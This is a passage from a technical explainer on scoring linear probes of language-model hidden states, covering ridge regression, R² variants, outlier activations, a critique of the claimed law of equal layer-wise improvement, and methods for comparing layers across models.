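where s² is the sum of the squared deviations of the hidden states from their mean in that direction. Directions with little variation shrink the most, and these are also the directions in which the least-squares weights are least reliable. Adding up the factors over all directions gives an effective number of dimensions. If half of 5,120 directions had a factor of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the probe would have about 2,560 effective dimensions.

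Ridge never fits the training data better than least squares, so it is useful only if the researcher chooses α by its performance on other data. The standard method is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher divides the training set into five parts. For each candidate α, they fit the probe on four parts and measure the error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then refit the probe on the whole training set, using the α with the lowest average error. The parts should consist of whole documents, for the same reason as in the main split.

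*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this procedure with five folds and tests the final probe on separate articles. Shen and colleagues tried nine values of α, from 0.001 to 100,000, and searched again each time they changed the set of features. The best α depends on the scale of the hidden states and the number of examples, so a wide range is sensible, and a comparison across layers needs a separate search for each layer. The search should not use the test set, because the best of nine scores will tend to be partly due to luck.

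Shen and colleagues had about 180,000 examples and a width of 768, which is far more data per dimension than in the Llama 2 case. A probe fitted on 80% of the examples to predict a feature from these hidden states would have a held-out penalty of only about 0.5%, so ridge would make little difference to the score.

### Changes to the hidden states that do and don't matter

As the first section noted, rotating the hidden states doesn't change a least-squares probe's predictions. The same is true of any invertible linear change. If h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix, a probe on h′ with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw makes the same predictions as a probe on h with weights w, once the constant is adjusted. Probes on h and h′ can therefore make exactly the same set of predictions, so least squares chooses the same predictions for both.

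One such change is batch normalisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. He and Su note that it does not affect the prediction residual.

The least-squares score therefore does not depend on how much of the hidden states' variance a feature accounts for. A feature that accounts for a thousandth of the variance can score as well as one that accounts for half. In one layer of their artificial-language model, Cagnetta and Acevedo found a variable that a linear probe could recover almost perfectly, although the variable explained less than about 10% of the hidden state's variance.

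Ridge regression depends on the scale of the hidden states. In the bracket example, α = 10 halves the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the FVU on the five positions from 0.36 to 0.52. If all the hidden states were ten times as large, the same α would leave the FVU at 0.36 to two decimal places, because a much smaller weight would give the same predictions and incur a smaller penalty. Many researchers standardise each coordinate first to reduce this dependence. The score then depends on the somewhat arbitrary choice of coordinates, so rotating the hidden states before standardising them can change it.

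No single matrix A can reproduce per-token normalisation, because the divisor varies between tokens. In the bracket example, RMSNorm would leave the hidden state 0 unchanged and turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 all into 1, which would raise the FVU of the best linear fit from 0.36 to 0.50. A real hidden state has thousands of coordinates and loses only its overall size, so the effect is usually much smaller, but not zero. He and Su found that their layer-by-layer pattern became noisier without this normalisation.

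### One score for many outputs

When the target is a vector, such as a one-hot code or a hidden state, there are two common ways to get a single R². One is to calculate R² for each output and take the unweighted average. The other is to pool the sums of squares over all outputs before dividing, which gives outputs with more variance more weight.

Suppose one output has a variance of 100 and an R² of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1. The plain average is 0.5, while the pooled score is (90 + 0.1)/101 = 0.89. Both are correct, but they measure different things because the pooled score weights each output by its variance. Changing the units of one output can change the pooled score but not the plain average, while rotating the outputs can change the plain average but not the pooled score.

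The one-hot formula in the previous section is a pooled score, and so is the ratio Cagnetta and Acevedo use to measure how well a probe recovers a variable. For one-hot targets, the plain average would give a token that appears once in the test set as much influence as "the", and it would be undefined if any token were missing from the set. The scikit-learn function *r2_score* takes the plain average by default, so researchers must request the pooled version.

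Some papers also use a different denominator, dividing by the sum of the squared targets without subtracting the mean. In the bracket example, the squared targets add up to 55, so this uncentred version of R² would be 1 − 3.6/55 = 0.93 rather than 0.64. Guessing 3 every time would score 0.82 rather than 0. Cagnetta and Acevedo use an uncentred score for how well another network reconstructs hidden states, and they point out that it measures a share of the squared norm. Such a score is not comparable with an ordinary R² unless the mean of the targets is close to zero.

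### A few tokens with huge norms

Squared errors give large values a lot of influence, and some hidden states are extremely large. Cagnetta and Acevedo describe tokens with norms ten to a hundred times larger than those of any other token. The first token of every text was one of them, and in Qwen3-8B a text sometimes had a second, often a digit. If one token in 1,000 has a norm 100 times larger than the rest, it accounts for 91% of the total squared norm.

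In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these large values to one layer. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state is about as large as those of the other tokens. The residual stream then carries the large values through later layers. A score that uses hidden states as the target can therefore jump between two neighbouring layers because of one token in each text.

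*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports single entries of about 8,000 in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30–40 in those of Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large entries, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance, while it took hundreds to explain the same share in models where the entries grew gradually. In the models with large entries, a regression that predicted only those one or two components would have a high pooled R², even if its predictions for ordinary tokens were useless.

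Cagnetta and Acevedo ran into this problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a hidden state from a small number of active features. In layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. They excluded every token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median, which removed at most 0.9% of the tokens in any model. This changed the score by less than 0.03 in four of the five models, but without it Qwen3-8B's score would have mostly measured the excluded tokens. The exact threshold made no difference because the excluded tokens had much larger norms than the rest.

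Huge values also cause problems when the hidden states are the probe's input. If an entry is 8,000, an error of 0.01 in its weight changes the prediction by 80. Standardising creates a different problem, because it shrinks the differences among ordinary tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 8,000 for one token in 10,000 and has a standard deviation of 1 among the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 80, so standardising reduces the others' standard deviation to about 1/80. To use those differences, a ridge probe needs a weight 80 times as large, which makes the penalty on that weight 6,400 times as large.

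This may help to explain a result in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, where ridge probes predicted several quantities from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states with and without the first principal component. Removing that component raised the held-out R² for the entropy of the model's next-token distribution from 0.62 to 0.78. Removing an input can never improve a least-squares fit on its own training data, so the gain must come from the ridge penalty or from better predictions on new text. But for surprisal, which is higher for tokens the model gave a lower probability, the R² fell from 0.55 to 0.19. The hidden states' norm alone predicted surprisal with an R² of 0.32, so the large values can carry information about some targets. Reporting scores both with and without the largest tokens is therefore better than removing them by default.

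## The claim that every layer improves next-token prediction equally

He and Su's main result is that a language model's prediction residual (PR), the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for the next token's index, shrinks by about the same factor at every layer. They call this the law of equi-learning and write it as

PR_ℓ ≈ ρ^(ℓ−1) × PR₁

where PR_ℓ is the residual after layer ℓ and the decay ratio ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from model to model. With a PR₁ of 0.80 and a ρ of 0.95, the residuals after the next three layers would be 0.76, 0.72 and 0.69. Taking logarithms gives

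log PR_ℓ ≈ log PR₁ + (ℓ − 1) log ρ

so a graph of log PR against the layer number should be a straight line. He and Su measured how straight it is with the Pearson correlation, which is −1 for points that lie exactly on a falling line. Their main results cover 20 models, with correlations from −0.983 to −0.997. They conclude that every layer, from the lowest to the highest, contributes equally to predicting the next token.

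### Models and texts

The oldest and smallest of the 20 models is GPT-1, with 117 million parameters. The others include GPT-2 XL, 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and three generations of Microsoft's phi models. Two designs, RWKV and Mamba, are not transformers and carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Many models appear both in their original form and after further training as assistants, and this training made little difference to the law. Six of the 20 are versions of Mistral 7B, so the sample contains fewer than 20 independent cases.

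He and Su used 3,000 sentences from BookCorpus, 200 texts from C4, and 100 texts each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia, peS2o, the Pile, RedPajama and OSCAR. For the main results, they generally chose the collection that gave each model the strongest correlation.

### When the pattern appears

The law is a product of training. He and Su followed Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, and found that the law emerged after about 8,000 of 143,000 steps. This is good evidence that the law does not come from the architecture or the token numbering alone, since both were the same from the start.

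The training data also affect how closely a model follows the law. He and Su compared GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained on either C4 or OSCAR, probing both with OpenWebText. The law was noisier in the models trained on OSCAR, which He and Su suggest is because OSCAR was deduplicated less thoroughly.

He and Su studied model size using the GPT-2, RWKV-Raven and Mamba series, with at least four sizes of each. Larger models had lower residuals at both the first and the last layer. The decay ratio ρ is harder to compare, because larger models usually have more layers. If two models have the same total improvement, the deeper one must have a ρ closer to 1. A 20% total fall in the residual requires a ρ of 0.980 over 12 layers but 0.995 over 48. He and Su leave open how ρ depends on depth and training data. They suggest that developers could aim for a low value of ρ^(L−1), the ratio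 of the last layer's residual to the first's in a model with L layers.

The law failed for T5, which was trained to restore deleted stretches of text. It also failed for BERT, which was trained to fill in masked tokens, when the target was the next token. These failures might mean that the law requires training on next-token prediction. But BERT and T5's encoder also read text in both directions. Unless the researcher cuts off the text after a given position, the hidden state there can already contain information about the next token, and a next-token probe would partly measure copying.

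He and Su also varied the target in four models, from the token before the current one to the token two places ahead. In deeper layers, the linear fit was worse for earlier tokens and better for later ones. He and Su describe this as a flow of information. But the scores measure only how well a linear function of the hidden state predicts a token's index, and that fit could get worse for earlier tokens even if the hidden state still contained enough information to identify them.

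### How small the steps are

GPT-1 has one of the two strongest correlations, −0.997, with a decay ratio of about 0.993. Each layer therefore removes about 0.7% of the remaining residual. Between the first and the twelfth layer there are eleven steps, so the total reduction is

1 − 0.993¹¹ = 0.074

or about 7%. At this rate it would take 99 layers to halve the residual.

Over such a small range, an exponential curve is almost the same as a straight line. If both start at 1 and end at 0.926, they differ by at most 0.0007. We therefore cannot tell from the GPT-1 data whether each layer reduces the residual by an equal factor or by an equal amount. Deeper models offer a better test. With the same ρ over the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the residual would fall by 28%, and the two curves would differ by up to 1.2% of the starting value, which would still be easy to miss if the points are noisy.

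Whether the steps are equal also depends on whether they are measured in the residual or in R². Suppose GPT-1's first-layer residual were 0.9, so that R² was 0.1, and the residual were multiplied by ρ = 0.993 at each step. R² would then grow by 6.3% at the first step but by only 3.6% at the last. There's no obvious reason to prefer one scale to the other. The residual also has a floor above zero, so it can't keep shrinking by the same factor indefinitely, and the law can only be an approximation over a limited range of depths.

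### What a correlation near −1 allows

Any steady decline produces a strong correlation, so a correlation of −0.99 is not strong evidence for equal steps. The table below shows hypothetical 12-layer models with no noise. In the first five, the step size in log PR changes evenly from the first step to the last.

| Steps in log PR | Correlation with layer number |
|---|---|
| All equal | −1.000 |
| First step twice the last | −0.995 |
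| First step three times the last | −0.989 |
| First step five times the last | −0.980 |
| Last step zero | −0.956 |
| Every second step zero, the others equal | −0.990 |

In the last row, five of the eleven steps bring no improvement, yet the correlation is well within He and Su's range. The correlation shows that the residual falls fairly steadily over the model as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about whether neighbouring layers contribute equally. A more direct test would report the ratio PR_(ℓ+1)/PR_ℓ for each layer, with an error estimate from repeated samples of text, and check whether the ratios differ by more than chance.

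In-sample scoring is a smaller problem here, since it leaves the slope almost unchanged.

### Choosing the text

He and Su's supplement gives the correlations for all 160 combinations of model and text collection. Only 49 are as strong as −0.983, the weakest correlation in the main results. The following table shows the range for eight of the models.

| Model | Strongest correlation | Weakest correlation |
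|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.884 (RedPajama) |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.994 (BookCorpus) | −0.957 (OSCAR) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.988 (peS2o) | −0.913 (BookCorpus) |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.993 (BookCorpus) | −0.938 (peS2o) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −0.991 (C4) | −0.850 (BookCorpus) |
| phi-2 | −0.993 (BookCorpus) | −0.890 (peS2o) |
| RWKV 14B | −0.991 (C4) | −0.952 (RedPajama) |
| Mamba 2.8B | −0.997 (BookCorpus) | −0.966 (RedPajama) |

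The weakest correlation, −0.850, allows for large departures from the law. A smooth curve with this correlation could fall over the first 70% of the layers and rise over the rest. Mistral's actual curve may look different, but a correlation this weak is hard to reconcile with equal improvement at every layer.

Choosing the best of eight collections makes the law look more regular than it would on a typical text. He and Su acknowledge the selection, but respond that the residual still tends to fall with depth on unsuitable text and that a clear law requires suitable probing data. They also tested GPT-1 on three specialised collections and found correlations of −0.990 for medical textbooks, −0.995 for legal texts and −0.998 for speeches in the US Congress. These results ease the concern for GPT-1, but He and Su don't report this test for any other model.

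They suggest that the best collections are high-quality and resemble the models' training data. The best collection was peS2o for Llama 1 and Llama 2 but BookCorpus for Llama 3, and they take this change as a sign that models with better training data may need better probing data.

The vocabulary is a more likely explanation. Llama 3 also has a new vocabulary, and the correlations for all the models largely divide by vocabulary size. Eleven models (Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and phi-3) have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, and BookCorpus gives the weakest correlation for all of them. The other nine have larger vocabularies, and BookCorpus gives the strongest correlation for seven. Microsoft's phi series is particularly hard to explain by data quality. BookCorpus gives the strongest correlation for phi-2 but the weakest for the newer phi-3, which switched to Llama 2's vocabulary.

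The numbering of punctuation may be part of the reason. The comma and the full stop have some of the lowest indices in GPT-2's vocabulary but come near the end of Llama 2's. BookCorpus consists of novels, whose dialogue contains a lot of punctuation. An index probe on a Llama 2 model may therefore depend heavily on predicting when a punctuation mark comes next, which need not improve at the same rate as the prediction of other tokens. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to move the punctuation marks to low indices and repeat the fit.

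### Renumbering the tokens

He and Su shuffled the whole vocabulary for GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B Instruct, RWKV-Raven 14B and Mamba 2.8B. The residual still tended to fall with depth, but the law was much less clear. They conclude that byte pair encoding orders tokens meaningfully and that this order is critical to the law.

That may well be true, but it narrows the claim. The four-token example showed that renumbering the tokens is enough to move the FVU from 0 to 1. If the steps are equal under one numbering but not under another, their equality depends partly on the numbering, not only on the model's predictions. The results still support the weaker finding that a linear probe can predict the next token more easily from deeper layers.

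A single shuffle is also a noisy test. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens make up 23–25% of English Wikipedia, depending on the model's tokenizer, so the score after a shuffle depends heavily on which numbers a few tokens receive. Averaging the residual and total sums of squares over many shuffles before dividing would solve this, and the result approaches the one-hot FVU. Plotting that score against depth would show whether the law holds for the identity of the next token, regardless of how the tokens are numbered.

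He and Su also tried a measure that ignores the numbering, called separation fuzziness. It treats each possible next token as a class and asks how tightly the hidden states of each class cluster around their own mean, compared with the distances between the class means. With h̄ₖ for the mean hidden state of class k, nₖ for the number of hidden states in that class, n for the total number and h̄ for the overall mean,

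SS_w = (1/n) Σₖ Σ_(h in class k) (h − h̄ₖ)(h − h̄ₖ)ᵀ

SS_b = (1/n) Σₖ nₖ (h̄ₖ − h̄)(h̄ₖ − h̄)ᵀ

D = tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where ⁺ marks the Moore–Penrose inverse, which exists even if SS_b has no ordinary inverse. In a model of width 1, suppose the hidden states are 1 and 3 before "cat" and 7 and 9 before "dog". The class means are 2 and 8, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 9, so D is 1/9, or 0.11. Lower values mean better separation.

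The result was similar to that of the shuffle. In the same four models, separation fuzziness tended to fall with depth, but not in a clear geometric pattern. He and Su suggest that the measure suits language models badly because there are more tokens than dimensions, and because very similar or even identical contexts can precede different tokens, so the classes necessarily overlap. Both reasons are plausible, and a failure under this measure alone would not be strong evidence against the law. But both tests without the original numbering give the same result, which is stronger evidence.

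The law's dependence on normalisation is less of a concern, because the models normalise the hidden states before each layer. He and Su also found a clear pattern when they standardised each hidden state across its coordinates, so the result doesn't depend on the exact form of normalisation.

### The earlier law of data separation

Separation fuzziness comes from earlier work on image classification. In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (2022), He and Su trained simple feedforward networks to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes and measured D after each layer on the training images. They found

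D_ℓ ≈ ρ^ℓ × D₀

with correlations between −0.997 and −1.000 for networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers. Here the evidence for a constant factor is much stronger than in GPT-1. One of the 20-layer networks had a ρ of 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and ended at 2% of its starting value. Halfway through, an exponential curve would be at 0.15 of the starting value and a straight line at 0.51, so nobody could confuse the two.

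However, He and Su made a similar selection in their experiments, trying five or seven learning rates for each network and keeping the one that gave the clearest law. The law did not appear without batch normalisation, was less pronounced in an 18-layer residual network than in shallower ones, and did not seem to hold for BERT. Some networks that did not follow the law still performed well on test data, though He and Su could adjust the settings to restore the law without losing accuracy. Three other researchers reproduced the experiments, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

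He and Su also give a reason why equal steps might be useful. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a quarter of its starting value, either by factors of 0.5 and 0.5 or by factors of 0.25 and 1. If a disturbance to the weights raises each factor by 0.01, their product becomes 0.260 in the first case and 0.263 in the second. In general, equal factors minimise the effect of a small disturbance that is the same at every layer. They acknowledge that such a uniform disturbance is unlikely. The argument also doesn't explain how training would produce equal factors.

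### Deep linear networks

The most rigorous explanations concern deep linear networks, in which every layer is just a matrix multiplication. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that a simplified form of separation fuzziness falls at least geometrically across the layers of these networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*. Their result requires classes of equal size, training examples that are nearly orthogonal to one another, and more dimensions than examples. The weights must also be close to the smallest that solve the task, approximately low-rank, and balanced across layers.

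The proof relies on balanced layers stretching the hidden states by similar amounts. If each layer preserves the directions that separate the classes and halves the hidden states along all other directions, the variance within classes shrinks by a factor of about four at every layer, while the variance between classes stays the same. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance therefore falls geometrically. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with non-linear networks.

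He and Su regard the assumptions as too strong for real language models. A more basic problem is that each hidden state in a deep linear network is a linear function of the input. A linear probe on the input can make any prediction that one on a later layer can, so with enough data the PR can never fall with depth in such a network. The ratio in these proofs falls because it depends on the scale of each direction, which does not affect a least-squares probe's predictions. An explanation of the law for next-token prediction must therefore involve non-linear layers or attention, which the linear theory leaves out.

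### Springs and friction

In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) compare a network to a row of blocks joined by springs, with a force pulling the last block towards a target. Each spring's extension represents one layer's improvement in the logarithm of data separation. Friction under the blocks represents non-linearity, and random shaking represents training noise.

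Without friction or noise, all the springs extend equally, as in He and Su's law. Friction absorbs some of the force before it reaches the far end of the row, so the springs near the pulled end extend more. In a network, this means the deep layers contribute more of the improvement. Shaking helps the blocks overcome friction and evens out the extensions, but too much shaking makes the shallow layers contribute most of the improvement.

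Shi and colleagues found the same three patterns in real networks trained on handwritten digits. They varied the non-linearity and four sources of noise, including the learning rate and the batch size, and averaged the results over ten runs. The networks with nearly equal steps had the highest test accuracy. But equal steps required a balance between non-linearity and noise, and Shi and colleagues call the law brittle because as many networks deviate from it as follow it. In one 20-layer network, layers 14 to 18 added no further separation. They also found a similar pattern in regression tasks, where they measured the error of the best linear fit at each layer, which is close to the PR.

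He and Su object that the theory is mostly an analogy, because it does not say which parts of a network correspond to friction or elastic energy, and because language models differ greatly from the small networks in the experiments. Both points are fair, but the experiments are still hard to reconcile with a universal law. If equal steps require a particular balance, it would be surprising for GPT-1, Llama 3, RWKV and Mamba all to have reached it under very different training regimes. Perhaps standard training methods lead to this balance because it goes with good performance. Alternatively, a correlation of −0.98 may be too loose a criterion to reveal the differences between layers.

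### Evidence since 2024

No other group appears to have directly replicated the next-token law, and no paper appears to be devoted to criticising it. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) cites the law as an established finding but does not retest it.

Other measures often show less even progress through the layers. A common one, the logit lens, applies the model's own readout to the hidden states of earlier layers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used it and found that the probabilities of likely next words changed sharply at GPT-2's last layer but rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) also used the logit lens, and found that the correct token typically emerged around the middle layers and that later layers mainly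 raised its probability. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni used trained maps instead and divided the layers of eight models into three phases.

None of these results directly contradicts the law, because they measure different things. For example, the logit lens can give a low probability to a token that a trained probe would recover easily, if the hidden state is not yet in the form that the readout requires. But the results do count against the broader conclusion that all layers contribute equally to prediction. A layer can also contribute in ways that the PR does not reflect at first, such as by collecting information from earlier positions that a later layer turns into a prediction. The improvement in PR would then appear only at the later layer.

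He and Su draw several practical suggestions from the law, including using different learning rates for different layers, pruning in ways that preserve the equal steps, and interpreting all layers together rather than a few. Interpreting all layers together makes sense even if the steps are unequal, since the residual does tend to fall throughout the model. The first two suggestions depend much more on exact equality and would need their own experiments, with a score that does not change when the tokens are renumbered.

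## Comparing layers and models by linear maps

When researchers compare layers of one model, the hidden-state width, text and target stay the same. So does the total sum of squares, which means the ratio of two layers' fractions of variance unexplained (FVUs) equals the ratio of their squared errors. Two models can differ in vocabulary, tokenization and hidden-state width, and each of these differences can change the score.

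### Different vocabularies

Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Llama 2's, so the same word usually has a different index in each model, and Llama 3's one-hot codes are about four times as long. A larger vocabulary also tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. For example, one vocabulary might contain "photosynthesis" as a single token while another splits it into "photos" and "ynthesis". The second half is almost certain once the first has appeared, so the model that splits the word gets an extra, easy prediction. This raises its average score even if it is no better at predicting text.

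Cross-entropy can be corrected for differences in tokenization by adding it up over the whole text and dividing by the number of characters. If one model splits a 1,000-character text into 250 tokens and its probe has a cross-entropy of 3.0 per token, the total is 750, or 0.75 per character. If another model splits the same text into 200 tokens and its probe has a cross-entropy of 3.5 per token, the total is 700, or 0.70 per character. The second probe is worse per token but better per character. The correction works because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the text. Squared errors don't combine this way, so FVU comparisons are safest between models that share a tokenizer.

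### How width can look like a benefit of scale

Models in the same series usually share a tokenizer but differ in width. Suppose the best possible linear probe had an FVU of 0.8 for every size of Pythia, and a researcher fitted a probe for each size on 51,100 pairs, the most that He and Su could have had for Llama 2 13B. The overfitting formulas from earlier would then give the following scores.

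| Model | Width | FVU on the fitting data | FVU on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.784 | 0.816 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.736 | 0.870 |

The larger models seem to predict the next token better on the fitting data and worse on new data. Both trends come entirely from the number of weights in the probe, so neither is evidence about the models.

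He and Su found lower residuals in larger models, and width could account for part of this. Their RWKV-Raven models range in width from 2,048 to 5,120. If they used the same 200 C4 texts for the whole series, they had at most 102,200 pairs, and overfitting alone would lower the largest model's FVU by about 3% relative to the smallest's. That is about the reduction over four layers at GPT-1's rate of 0.7% per layer. However, they also found that the ratio of the last layer's residual to the first's was lower in larger models. Overfitting can't explain this trend, because both layers have the same width and the overfitting factor cancels.

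Using more text would remove the overfitting, but wider layers would still have some advantage. A wider layer gives the probe more functions of the input to combine, even if the layer's weights are random. He and Su suggest that the size of the first layer's vectors may explain why larger models score better at that layer. An untrained model of the same width is a useful control. Another is to randomly project all the hidden states to the same number of dimensions, although this discards more information from the wider models.

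### Predicting one set of hidden states from another

Researchers can avoid choosing a code for the tokens by using hidden states as the target. They run two models on the same text, or take two layers of one model, and predict one set of hidden states from the other. Two models still need to share a tokenizer, or their token positions won't line up.

Let X be a table of the target hidden states, with one row per token position and one column per dimension, and let Y be the same for the predictors. After subtracting each column's mean, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the similarity as

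R²_LR = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

where B is the matrix that gives the smallest error. This is the pooled R² from earlier, so high-variance dimensions of X count for more.

The R² of a linear map between two models' hidden states depends on which model is predicted from which. Suppose model A's hidden state is the pair (a, b) and model B's is a alone, where a and b are unrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. A linear map can predict B's hidden states perfectly from A's. In the other direction, it can predict a but not b, which gives an R² of 4/5. If b had a variance of 100 instead, this would fall to 4/104, although the two models would share the same information as before.

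Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two sides equally. It looks for a direction in each set of hidden states such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair and p is the smaller of the two widths, a common summary is

R²_CCA = Σρᵢ² / p

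Kornblith and colleagues show that the regression index averages the same squared correlations as CCA, but weights each one according to how much of the target's variance lies along that direction, whereas CCA weights them all equally.

They recommend a third index, centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the same pairs of tokens have similar hidden states in both models. High-variance directions in either model's hidden states have more influence on the score.

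| Index | b has variance 1 | b has variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, B from A | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, A from B | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Applying an invertible linear map to either model's hidden states does not change the CCA score. The regression score stays the same only if the map is applied to the predictors. Rotations and uniform rescaling do not change the CKA score, but stretching some directions more than others can.

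Kornblith and colleagues argue that it is a drawback for a similarity index to be unaffected by all invertible linear changes to the hidden states. When the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, such an index gives the same result for all hidden states of full rank. In regression, this happens because the probe has enough weights to fit any training targets, and testing on held-out data reveals the overfitting.

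They also tested the indices on ten image networks that had the same design but different starting weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4% and CCA 10.6%. The ranking changed for the residual streams of ten small translation transformers, where CCA was right 95.2% of the time, linear CKA 73.6% and regression 36.9%. One possible reason is that neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so the differences between them lie in low-variance directions that barely affect a regression score.

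### Matching the layers of two Qwen models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used linear maps to ask whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They took Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, and trained a map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one. With f for the map, they scored it by the relative error

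‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

The error was generally lowest for layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If the extra layers in the large model did new kinds of computation, the small model's hidden states should have predicted some of the large model's layers poorly. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model more likely spreads the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

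The relative error differs from an FVU because, like the uncentred R² described earlier, it doesn't subtract the mean of the hidden states. Always guessing the mean can therefore give a low error. The size of the mean can differ between layers, so comparing errors across layers of the large model is unsafe. Finding the best match for one layer is safer, because the target is fixed and all the candidates have the same width.

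The matching pattern is good evidence that the two models develop in a similar order, but weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new. New features could lie in low-variance directions, where they would hardly affect the error. Any two models whose hidden states change gradually from representing the input to representing the output might also match best at similar relative depths. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pair of models, because the maps alone took 80 GPU-days. Both models come from the same series, so similar training data may explain some of the match. Also mapping from the large model to the small one would show how much of the mismatch arises because the large model's hidden states contain more information.

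### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Another way to compare layers is to turn each one's hidden states into a prediction and measure how far it is from the model's final output. The logit lens from the previous section does this without any training. With W_U for the readout matrix and Norm for the model's last normalisation, its prediction after layer ℓ is

q = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ))

If p is the model's actual output distribution, the usual score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

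KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example with three tokens and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, an early layer that gave each token a probability of one third would have a divergence of 0.27. It gives likely tokens more weight, which avoids the main problem with squared errors on logits.

As noted earlier, the logit lens can miss information that is not yet in the form the readout requires. The tuned lens corrects for this. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b, and replace the hidden state with

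h̃ = (I + A)h + b

before applying the same normalisation and readout. They choose A and b to minimise the divergence from the model's own output. If A and b are zero, the result is the logit lens.

Lombardo and colleagues compared the two lenses in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, training the tuned lenses on 226 million tokens. At the first layer, the tuned lens's top token matched the model's final top choice about 20–33% of the time. The logit lens's top token matched it about 1% of the time in the early layers. In the middle layers, the tuned lens reached about 56% and the logit lens 3–10%. The logit lens caught up only in roughly the last fifth of the layers, where it reached 30–50%.

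A linear map can therefore extract much of the information about the final prediction long before the model's own readout can use it. But some of this early success may come from the map A itself, which has 26 million entries at a width of 5,120, enough to learn which tokens often follow which.

### Do the two halves of a model do different work?

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the model, the divergence from the final output began to fall sharply, and the overlap between each layer's five most likely tokens and those in the final output rose. They interpret this as the start of a second stage, in which layers mainly refine the output probabilities.

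The comparison of lenses suggests another possible explanation, that the prediction improves steadily through all the layers and the middle layers start to put it into a form that suits the readout. Csordás and colleagues did not train tuned lenses on Llama, and the logit lens results alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

Their layer-skipping experiments are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a readout from the middle of the model. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems, then ran it again with one layer's output left out of the residual stream. They measured how much this changed what later layers added to the stream and the final probabilities. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but it affected the final probabilities about as much.

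They then skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few near the end. This suggests that the first half produces information that later tokens use, while the second half mainly helps predict the next token.

The same division into two halves appeared in several other Llama and Qwen models, but not in Qwen 3 32B. Its early layers seemed not to use one another's results from earlier positions, and it began to combine information across positions only around layer 40. Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters a lot for one token can look as important as one that matters for all of them.

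Lombardo and colleagues divide the layers into three phases instead. For each layer, they find the directions in which the tuned lens's matrix A changes the hidden state most, and measure how similar these are to the next layer's. The similarity rises through about the first 20% of the layers, stays fairly level for the next 59% and falls in the last 21%. They suggest that the model assembles candidate tokens in the first phase, narrows them down in the second and prepares the selected token for the readout in the third.

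Their evidence for the change near the end is good, since the logit lens improves there too and the updates become much larger. The number of phases is less certain, because they look for one boundary in each half of the curve, which would divide any smooth hump into three parts. The tuned lens's accuracy rises through all three phases without a jump at either boundary.

### Deeper models take smaller steps

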